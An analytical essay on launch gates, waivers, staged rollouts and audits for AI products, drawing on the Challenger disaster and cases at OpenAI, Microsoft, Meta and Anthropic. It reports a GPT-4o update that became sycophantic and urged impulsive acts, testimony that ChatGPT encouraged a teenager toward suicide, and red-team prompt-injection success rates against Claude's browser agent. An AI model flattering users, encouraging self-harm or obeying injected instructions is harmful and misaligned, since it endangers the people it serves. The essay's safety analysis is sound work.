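Stelling and colleagues studied the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed all of it. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, one of the twelve.

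One criterion measures whether the company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. The table shows scores on this criterion and on three others that affect whether a decision not to launch would be upheld.

| Company | Go/no-go rules | Halting development if safeguards fall short | People who can challenge management | Board committee overseeing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
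| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The go/no-go scores are high compared with the study's median overall company score of 18%. However, no company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds that its safeguards against misuse must meet. Most frameworks therefore explain how the company will decide, but give outsiders little basis for predicting the decision or disputing it.

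The overall scores reflect almost none of this, because the go/no-go criterion makes up a quarter of a quarter of a quarter of the total, or about 1.6%. If xAI raised its score on that criterion from 10% to 75%, its total would rise by about one percentage point.

Some of the scores are also debatable. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for halting development, the same score they gave Meta, even though they call Meta's commitment to stop clear. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they publish their reasons so that readers can disagree.

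Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. Their scores also don't measure how a company behaves, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. OpenAI's 75% was for the framework it later applied to Astra, yet outsiders still couldn't tell which finding its advisory group had made. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

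### Waivers and the Challenger launch

Launching with an unmet condition is sometimes reasonable. A sound waiver includes the reason, the approver's name, the interim safeguard and an expiry date. Suppose the invented company corrects its rota and repeats the 20 drills, and one handover takes 12 minutes because only one person works at night. The chief executive could give this reason in a signed waiver and attach the reviewer's objection. Until a second night worker starts, the assistant would connect people in crisis to an outside crisis line between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and the company would test that connection before launch. The waiver would expire after 14 days, and the assistant would then close at night unless all 20 new drills had passed.

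The expiry date needs an automatic consequence like this one. Otherwise, renewing the waiver is the easiest choice on day 14, and by the third renewal a 12-minute handover has become normal practice.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had put a *launch constraint* on the shuttle because of damaged O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight.

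The constraint followed an inspection in June 1985, which found that the main O-ring in one joint from an earlier flight had never sealed and that gas had eroded the backup ring. A constraint was supposed to stay in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed the constraint. He could also waive it, and did so for every later flight, including Challenger's. NASA's rules required his project to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but officials at the two levels above apparently didn't know about this one.

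Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews. The booster project hadn't classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

Mulloy had a technical argument for the waivers. Engineers had begun to test the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which he said guaranteed that the main ring could seal. But the test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas reach them. The Presidential Commission reported O-ring problems in nozzle joints on 12% of flights before engineers first raised the pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. This interim safeguard therefore contributed to the damage it was supposed to control. When a company grants a waiver, it should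 specify how it will check whether an interim safeguard is having this effect.

NASA imposed the constraint because of a problem in a nozzle joint, but Challenger was lost through a field joint, which connects segments of the booster. The report that tracked damage to field joints recorded no similar constraint, so the six ignored warnings were not clearly about the part that failed. However, one Marshall document applied the constraint to all O-ring anomalies, and in July 1985 an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew.

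The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes how people gradually came to treat anomalies as normal. Each safe flight seemed to justify the next, but a few successes are weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be a 74% chance of six safe flights in a row. If an AI company has waived the same launch condition six times without an incident, that is similarly weak evidence that the waiver is safe. The company should require a more senior signature for each renewal and show the number of earlier waivers at the top of the form.

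Challenger's last launch also went ahead despite objections unrelated to a waiver. The evening before, Morton Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. After NASA managers challenged this, the company's managers withdrew to confer, and one told the vice president for engineering to put on his management hat. They then recommended launching. The commission concluded that they had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. NASA's launch director never heard about the dispute. He testified that he wouldn't have launched had he known about the temperature limit.

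The next morning Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, warned about ice on the launch pad. Its representative said the company couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to fly, and a senior NASA engineer didn't take that as a "no". The ice didn't cause the accident, but the commission objected that NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe. A launch gate should count any answer other than "go" as a "no-go".

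### Three reported cases at AI companies

An early version of GPT-4 reached users in India in late 2022. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve such uses. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, The New York Times, 2024) reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested the model in Bing without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

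This is the best supported of the three cases because the company confirmed its central fact. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that management hadn't told OpenAI's directors about the missing approval, and that one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway. Microsoft never asked the safety board before the test, so nobody had to overrule it. The test would have needed a review under Google's broad definition of a launch.

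The rules since then haven't clearly closed this gap. Under California's frontier-model law, giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. It is arguable whether a small test on ordinary search users would qualify for that exception, so companies have good reason to define "launch" more broadly than the law defines deployment.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Some employees said anonymously that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report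 suggests that the launch date was settled before OpenAI had the safety evidence, but it doesn't show that a longer test would have changed the result.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the release, so outsiders couldn't check the test results at launch. California now requires large developers to publish a summary of such assessments by the time they release a model. Testing time apparently didn't grow, since the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. By the autumn of 2026 the company had paused work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had become more willing to miss a date, at least for its most capable models.

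Meta planned to change its launch check by automating up to 90% of its product risk reviews, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Previously, human reviewers had to approve a launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm for itself that it had met them. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

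Automating simple reviews is sensible, and the disagreement is mostly about which reviews are simple. The larger problem is that the team seeking to launch answers the review questions and then confirms its own compliance. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation and, according to Business Insider, attributed the cuts to its move from manual to automated reviews. The move to automation therefore seems to have lasted.

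### What the law requires before release

| Law | What must be in place by release | Documents or working safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A public safety framework and a report on the new model | Mainly documents |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Mainly documents |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | An assessment of the largest risks, measures that reduce them, and documentation | Both, but the company judges first whether the measures are enough |
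| California and New York laws on companion chatbots | A working protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Working safeguards |

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to *frontier models* and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must follow their own published frameworks, so whatever they promise there becomes a legal duty. The law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model or set a standard for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million and that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

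In its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with this law, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. A prosecutor could easily prove that the document was missing, but it would be much harder to prove that the risk wasn't "acceptable", because OpenAI decides what the word means. The law thus gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since violations of a precise threshold are easier to prove.

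The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have made it illegal for a developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks as well as describe them. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they give regulators a report on the model. Even so, some of the work can wait until after launch. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, because the Code does, but it has no finished risk levels for it. The company argues that monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

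The invented company rents its model, so none of these duties for frontier developers would apply to it. The two states' laws on companion chatbots might apply, because its assistant remembers users and may talk with them about personal matters. Both laws forbid a company to operate such a chatbot without a protocol for suicidal users. If they apply, no executive can lawfully waive the protocol, but the company can waive the ten-minute limit, which it chose itself.

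### Do strict gates teach people to avoid them?

The case against strict gates is that people learn to avoid them. A team can call a launch a test, split a large change into small ones, or describe a risky feature as a routine update. Google's launch engineers saw colleagues sidestep reviews they found too burdensome, and Microsoft's test in India shows that a whole company can avoid a review. A gate that people avoid may be worse than none, because executives believe somebody has checked the product.

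Defenders of gates reply that a company can scale its checks to the risk, as Google did with its short checklist. This answers most of the objection, because people have less reason to avoid a ten-minute check. But it also gives teams a reason to claim that their launches are low-risk, so someone outside the team has to rate the risk or at least verify the team's rating.

Random checks can catch launches that teams have wrongly labelled low-risk, without a full review of every launch with that label. If reviewers fully examine a random one in ten of these launches, and a team has mislabelled five, there is a 41% chance that they will examine at least one of the five. If they examine one in five, the chance is 67%. The company also has to compare its gate records with what it has released, because a sample drawn from the records can't include a launch that never had one.

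## How fast may the number of users grow while safety items are open?

The launch gate covers only how a product starts. Deferred safety items stay open as people join, and each new user adds to the harm an unfinished item could cause. How fast a company may add users depends partly on arithmetic and partly on an older dispute about whether it should learn about safety from its users at all.

### Learning from the first users

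OpenAI has defended early release more openly than most. At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, Sam Altman said that the company learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's transcript. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves gradually, the current system is the best guide to the next one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The company adds that it may limit riskier models to trusted users.

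Real use reveals things that tests miss. Two years after first letting developers build on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

Five months after the TED talk, Matthew Raine answered Altman before a US Senate subcommittee (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Raine's 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide on the day of the talk. Raine testified that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam toward suicide for months, and the family has sued OpenAI. He repeated Altman's phrase about low stakes and asked, "low stakes for who?" He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

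Altman was comparing current systems with more powerful ones to come, and had just said that the stakes rise as models improve, while Raine was talking about what one family can lose. But Altman also said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. With that many users, a harm that affects one in a million each week affects 500 people a week. Altman's argument is about releasing early in the technology's history, and it doesn't justify releasing to everyone at once.

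Some critics accept learning from release but object to how OpenAI does it. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the view of Miles Brundage, who helped plan the 2019 release of GPT-2. He considers that release a good example of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learnt at each one. But he thinks OpenAI has begun to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, goes further and calls the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

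The disagreement is mainly about what a company must show before the first users take part, and whether those users have agreed to the risk. Anthropic's testers joined a waiting list for a browser extension whose announcement dealt mostly with its dangers, whereas Adam Raine's parents thought ChatGPT was a study tool.

Raine's demand for proof of safety before launch, read literally, would keep every chatbot off the market, because nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will never mishandle a conversation. A company can reasonably insist on proof for severe and irreversible harms, which is what the blocking items are for, and learn about other harms from a small group of users. The remaining question is how small that group should be and how fast it may grow.

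### How exposure grows

Suppose a product starts with N₀ users and the number doubles every d weeks. After t weeks it has N₀ × 2^(t/d) users. Adding up the users over all the weeks from launch to week T gives the exposure in user-weeks:

exposure = N₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693. For the invented assistant, N₀ is 5,000 and d is six weeks, so the product of the first two factors is about 43,300.

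| Weeks the item stays open | Users at the end | Exposure in user-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 | 43,000 |
| 12 | 20,000 | 130,000 |
| 18 | 40,000 | 303,000 |
| 24 | 80,000 | 649,000 |
| 48 | 1,280,000 | 11 million |

These figures are higher than the earlier count of 30,000 user-weeks for the first six weeks because that count was based on the number of users staying at 5,000 and then doubling all at once. Smooth growth produces 44% more exposure.

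If an item takes 24 weeks instead of 12, its exposure is five times as high, and if it takes 48 weeks instead of 24, 17 times as high. A team used to ordinary delays will probably underestimate the effect of a delay, because a six-week slip feels the same in week 12 as it did at the start, even though in week 12 it more than doubles the exposure so far.

A date alone is therefore a poor deadline for a deferred item. If the number of users doubles every three weeks, the assistant will accumulate about 325,000 user-weeks in 12 weeks instead of 130,000. A deadline set at a number of users comes sooner when growth is faster, but it never comes if growth stops below that number, and 5,000 users still produce 260,000 user-weeks in a year. Setting both deadlines and applying whichever comes first is safer.

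The company can also start from the number of faults it will accept and use the formula to work out how fast the number of users may grow. Suppose a fault loses a user's saved notes once in every 10,000 user-weeks, and the company is willing to restore them for about 20 people before it finishes the repair. That allows 200,000 user-weeks, which the planned growth would use up in about 15 weeks. If the repair needs 24 weeks, the number of users may double only about every 18 weeks. Such an allowance makes sense only for harms the company can put right, which excludes leaks and deaths.

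### What a trouble-free pilot proves

The calculation above assumes the company knows how often the fault occurs. Usually it knows only that nothing went wrong in a pilot. Suppose it holds the assistant at 5,000 users for four weeks, which is 20,000 user-weeks, and sees no severe event such as a leaked conversation.

If each user-week independently has a chance p of an event, the chance of seeing no events in n user-weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate when no events have been seen.

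For the pilot, 3/20,000 is 0.00015, which allows 15 events a week at 100,000 users. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the pilot whether it is. If the rate were one in 100,000 user-weeks, a pilot of this size would record no events about 82% of the time, yet 100,000 users would have an average of one event a week.

The bound covers only events that the company notices. If the company detects a fifth of them, the clean record is consistent with up to 75 events a week instead of 15. Planting failures, as the reviewer did in the readiness check, helps to measure the detection rate. All ten planted replies raised an alert, but by the same kind of reasoning, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, even for failures just like the planted ones.

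It is also doubtful that the 20,000 user-weeks are independent, because they come from the same 5,000 people. If the danger depends mostly on who the person is, the pilot gives only 5,000 chances to see a problem. The bound is then 3/5,000, or up to 60 affected people among 100,000.

By this arithmetic, multiplying the number of users by k after m clean weeks at one size could still produce up to 3k/m events a week. Going from 5,000 users to 100,000 after four clean weeks means k is 20, which gives the 15 events above. Doubling the number of users after six clean weeks could produce up to one event a week.

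This is a good argument for growing in small steps, and it partly supports people who want to release early. A company that stayed at 5,000 users would need 60 weeks without an event to bring the bound at 100,000 users down to one event a week. A company that doubles its users in steps collects evidence much faster, and at each step it risks only a little more than it has already tested.

### Who and what a pilot leaves out

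Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that later users and their circumstances will resemble the first ones. For its browser pilot, Anthropic asked for trusted testers without sensitive setups and drew them from subscribers to a plan that costs $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). This selection protects the people most likely to get hurt, but it also makes a pilot without incidents weak evidence that the product is safe for a teenager, or for an accountant with clients' files open in another tab.

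Attackers are usually absent from small pilots too. Criminals have little reason to write hidden instructions for an assistant with 5,000 users, so a pilot may see few successful attacks only because few were attempted, even if the product's defenses are weak. Attempts can increase quickly once the product has a million users.

The company therefore has to provide its own attackers and give them time. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model with strong attacks of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded about 99% of the time with a hundred, so the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries. But a company that reported only the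 4.7% would make its product look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

Harms that develop slowly don't show up in a short pilot, however many people take part. Raine describes conversations that changed over several months, from homework help to something far more dangerous. Growth makes such harms even harder to see. If the number of users doubles every six weeks and nobody leaves, half of users have joined in the past six weeks, and only a quarter have used the product for 12 weeks or more. A harm that takes three months to develop will look rare until growth slows, and then it will seem to increase suddenly.

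A pilot can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. But the update had made the model sycophantic, and it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the trial looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns, none of which would catch flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well.

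The rollout to everyone took two days, ending on 25 April. The problem was obvious by that Sunday, and the full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Two days at that size could amount to 140 million user-weeks, more than 200 times what the invented assistant would accumulate in its first 24 weeks.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The fault showed up in real use within days, after every planned test had missed it. A slower rollout would have exposed far fewer people to it, but only if OpenAI had been watching for the right behaviour, since its small trial had not revealed it. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch and may add a trial phase for volunteers.

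### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to general release

Anthropic's browser extension is the best-documented case of a company widening access while a known weakness remained unfixed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date the first five steps of the expansion and put the start on 26 August, a day later than the announcement.

| Date | Who had access | What else changed | Attack success rate announced with the step |
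|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2%, down from 23.6% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone else on the Max waiting list | A new default model, and work across several tabs | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approved plans that run without further questions | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
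| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows, and a link to Anthropic's coding tool | None |
| 2026 | General release on all paid plans | Claude approves its own lower-risk actions by default | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models |

The first figure comes from the pilot's 123 test cases. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He credited Anthropic with being more open about the danger than anyone else he had seen, and noted that the company didn't recommend the mode it had tested, in which Claude acts without asking. But he doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about such risks. SiliconANGLE raised the related problem that people who see too many confirmation prompts start dismissing them.

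Willison is right that nobody should offer the public a product when one in nine attacks on it succeeds. Whether 1,000 volunteers may use it is harder to decide, because that depends on how many attacks they meet, a number Anthropic's announcements don't include. If each tester met one real attack during the pilot and the test rate applied, about 112 attacks would have succeeded, which would be hard to defend. If only one tester in a hundred met an attack, one attack would probably have succeeded, and Anthropic would have learnt something from it.

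The first widening was also large, a tenfold increase after only three weeks. Even if the pilot had no incidents in that time, there could be up to ten a week afterwards by the 3k/m rule. Anthropic published no count of incidents, so the pilot may have had some.

The November step had better support. In an article on its defences, Anthropic reported tests with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each target. Sonnet 4, an older model, failed 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards, while Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the time with the new ones. Anthropic wrote that the improvements had informed its decision to widen access and that a 1% rate still represents meaningful risk, but it gave no threshold.

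If the number of attacks per user stays the same, 8,000 users at a 1.4% success rate suffer as many successful attacks as 1,000 users at 11.2%, and any growth beyond 8,000 leads to more successful attacks than before. Anthropic had passed 8,000 users in September, before it published the lower rate. A launch condition could limit the attack success rate multiplied by the number of users.

Anthropic's support page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for a later model, Opus 4.8. The pilot's rate was about 140 times higher, but it came from a different test, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that its newest models had reached 0% on the older test, so Anthropic retired it and switched to stronger attacks written by professional testers. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards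 of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time.

The same model had scored 1.4% when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the models and graded the results, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the people who got access that November were probably less well protected than the published rate suggested. According to the support page, the 0.08% comes from a combination of known attack techniques, which sounds a lot like the November test. If it is the same test, Anthropic is still publishing a score from a test it considers too easy.

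In the newest results on the harder test, with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic says the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's more general test.

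As the rates fell, Anthropic also relaxed some interim safeguards. The pilot blocked financial websites completely, whereas the support page says Claude asks for permission before opening one. The same page advises users not to manage their finances with the extension and tells them they remain responsible for whatever Claude does. A company that loosens a safeguard while admitting more people should treat the change as a separate launch, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a new problem. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly told Nolan, when discussing OpenAI, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes. Every step in Anthropic's table added functions as well as users.

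Anthropic released its next browser agent much faster. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced a browser built into the company's desktop app, switched on by default, that would reach Pro, Max and Team subscribers over the coming week. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but can't eliminate it. A fair argument for the speed is that the new browser uses the safeguards Anthropic had developed for the extension. But the extension's first users had asked to join, while many people will get the built-in browser without having thought about its risks. If a serious fault goes unnoticed for more than a week, everyone on those plans will already have the browser.

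Beebom's *Anthropic Launches Claude AI Agent for Chrome* mentions that, shortly before the pilot began, researchers at the browser maker Brave found that a rival product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet, was also prone to prompt injection. Outsiders can't easily compare the companies. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 and Google's on Gemini 3 didn't break down attack success rates by type of product. Anthropic does publish its numbers, which is part of the reason they attract criticism.

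### Setting the stages

Before the launch, a company that plans to grow in stages should write down a user cap, a condition for lifting it, a minimum observation time and a trigger for reducing the number of users. The table shows a possible plan for the invented assistant, which launches without web access. The last column applies the 3/n bound to all the user-weeks so far, assuming the company would notice every severe event and has seen none.

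| User cap | Minimum time | Before the company raises the cap | Severe events a week still possible at the next cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 weeks | Deletion has passed its day-30 test or memory is off, and crisis staff pass drills for 10 conversations a week | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 6 weeks | The age estimator has passed, or the company admits only people whose age it has checked; crisis drills for 20 a week | 0.7 |
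| 20,000 | 6 weeks | A review of the earliest users finds no slow harm; crisis drills for 40 a week | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 6 weeks | The independent auditor has delivered its report; crisis drills for 80 a week | 0.5 |

Over 24 weeks, these caps limit exposure to 450,000 user-weeks, compared with 649,000 under smooth growth. If the company detects only a fifth of severe events, every figure in the last column is five times as high. The figure in the first row would then be five events a week, which is a reason to improve detection before raising the first cap.

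The minimum time matters because a team under pressure may meet every other condition in the second week. Six weeks is too short to reveal harms that take months, so the company should keep tracking its first 5,000 users as a separate group. By the end of the third stage, those who stayed will have used the assistant for 18 weeks, and any slow harm should appear among them first. Combining their figures with those of 15,000 newer users would hide it.

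This assumes that the assistant stays the same. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in week ten, the clean weeks before that are much weaker evidence about the product people now use, and a cautious company would start counting again. A company whose supplier updates the model every month may never build up a long clean record. It then has to rely more on tests it can repeat after each update, and add users in smaller steps.

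When the company decides whether to scale back after an event, the cause usually matters more than the count. A single event in n user-weeks raises the 95% upper bound on the event rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is a smaller change than people expect. If the company finds that one conversation leaked because of a mistake, and it can fix the mistake and test the fix the same day, it may be able to continue. If it can't explain the leak within two days, it should close sign-up and turn off memory, since the next leak could come at any time.

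Closing sign-up stops exposure from accelerating, but 20,000 existing users still add 20,000 user-weeks every week, so a dangerous feature has to be turned off for them too. Removing existing users is the last resort, because some will have come to rely on the assistant, perhaps during a bad period in their lives, and losing it overnight could hurt them. The company should give those it removes notice if the fault allows it, let them export their saved conversations, and tell them where else to find help.

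## When may an independent audit come after launch, and what should trigger it?

The invented assistant can't grow beyond 40,000 users until an independent auditor delivers a report. The company could have hired the auditor months before launch. That would have been better for some questions, but for others the auditor would have had nothing to examine yet.

### What an auditor can judge before launch

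*SOC 2* is a common audit report on how well a service company protects the data it handles. Accounting firms write these reports under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often between three months and a year. A company can get a Type 1 report soon after setting up its controls, but it can't get a Type 2 report until the period is over.

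The assistant's crisis staff need both kinds of examination. Before launch, an auditor can read the rota, check that alerts go to a phone somebody carries, and watch a drill. After 12 weeks, the auditor can pick 25 of the 84 nights at random and check whether someone was on duty and answered the nightly test alert. If nobody had answered on eight of the 84 nights, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With only two such nights, the chance would be about 51%, so the audit can miss occasional lapses.

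SOC 2 is more useful for deciding when to audit than what to audit. Its criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An auditor could use them to test whether the assistant deletes conversations, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm could still receive a clean report.

An auditor can judge some controls only in use, so it makes sense to split the audit. The auditor reviews the design before launch, while changes are easy to make, and tests the controls once people are using the product. The second part can wait until after launch only if the company's own tests cover the severe harms, few people are using the product, and the company can stop adding users or turn off a feature when the auditor finds a problem. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the auditor has to answer any question that might stop the release before the weights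 are published.

### Choosing a trigger

Once a company has deferred an audit, it needs a *trigger*, the event that makes the audit due.

| Trigger | How a company can game it | How it can come too late |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | It grows as fast as it can before the date, or relaunches the product under a new name | Growth is faster than anyone planned |
| A number of users | It counts only some users, or averages the count over a long period | The company hires an auditor only when it reaches the number |
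| Revenue | It keeps the product free, or books the income later | A free product can harm many people before it earns anything |
| A new capability | It calls the change a routine update, or doesn't test for the capability | Users or attackers discover the capability first |
| A new group of users | It bans the group in its terms of service and never checks | The group is already using the product |

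When a product grows quickly, a trigger based on the average number of users takes effect well after the current number has passed the threshold. If the number of users doubles every six weeks, the average over the past 26 weeks is about a third of the current number. A trigger set at an average of 100,000 users would take effect in week 36, when the assistant had about 316,000.

Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford an audit than of how much harm its product could do. A trigger based on capability is more closely tied to potential harm, but the company usually runs the tests that would set it off. A trigger based on a new group of users tends to come late because people usually start using a product before the company offers it to them. Teenagers, for example, were using ChatGPT long before OpenAI launched a version for them.

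The best trigger for a first audit is probably a set number of users or a set date, whichever comes first. New capabilities and new groups of users are better triggers for repeating part of an audit. For instance, if the assistant later gains web access, the auditor should examine hidden instructions again but doesn't need to review the staff rota again.

### Counting back from the deadline

The trigger should set the date the company needs the report, and the company then has to work back to when the audit must start. Suppose the company let the assistant reach 100,000 users before the report, instead of 40,000. The audit takes 16 weeks, of which the auditor spends two planning, 12 watching the controls in use and two writing the report.

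The assistant's user count doubles every six weeks and reaches 100,000 in week 26. For the audit report to arrive by then, the audit must start by week 10, when the assistant has about 15,750 users. If the company waited until week 26 to start the audit, the report would arrive in week 42.

| Number of users doubles every | Week it reaches 100,000 | Latest start for the audit | Users at that point | Users when an audit begun in week 10 ends |
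|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 52 | Week 36 | 39,700 | 22,400 |
| 6 weeks | 26 | Week 10 | 15,750 | 100,000 |
| 4 weeks | 17 | Week 1 | 6,250 | 453,000 |
| 3 weeks | 13 | 3 weeks before launch | None | 2 million |

If the number of users doubles every three weeks, a plan to start the audit in week 10 fails badly. Starting it at 15,750 users instead would be of limited help, because the assistant would reach that number in week 5 and have about 635,000 users by the time the audit ended in week 21.

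Starting three weeks before launch doesn't quite work either, because the auditor can't watch controls in use until there are users. The auditor could plan the audit before launch and start watching on launch day, but the report would then arrive in week 14, when the assistant would have about 127,000 users unless the company enforced its cap. Holding the number at 100,000 for one week would solve the problem with very little downside, provided the company signed the contract before launch.

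The start dates in the table assume that the audit finishes on time and finds nothing to repair. If an audit begun in week 10 takes 20 weeks, the assistant will have about 160,000 users when the report arrives, unless the company closes sign-up. If repairs and rechecking take six weeks, the latest start moves from week 10 to week 4, when the assistant will have about 7,900 users.

The assistant's actual limit of 40,000 users is stricter. With smooth growth, the assistant would reach it in week 18, so the auditor would have to start by week 2. The company's staged caps hold the number of users at 40,000 until at least week 24, so the audit could start by week 8, or by week 2 if the company allows six weeks for repairs.

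The company's condition for the audit requires only that the auditor deliver a report, so a report full of severe findings would satisfy it. The company should also require the auditor to recheck the fix for every severe finding before growth resumes.

### Audits that the law requires

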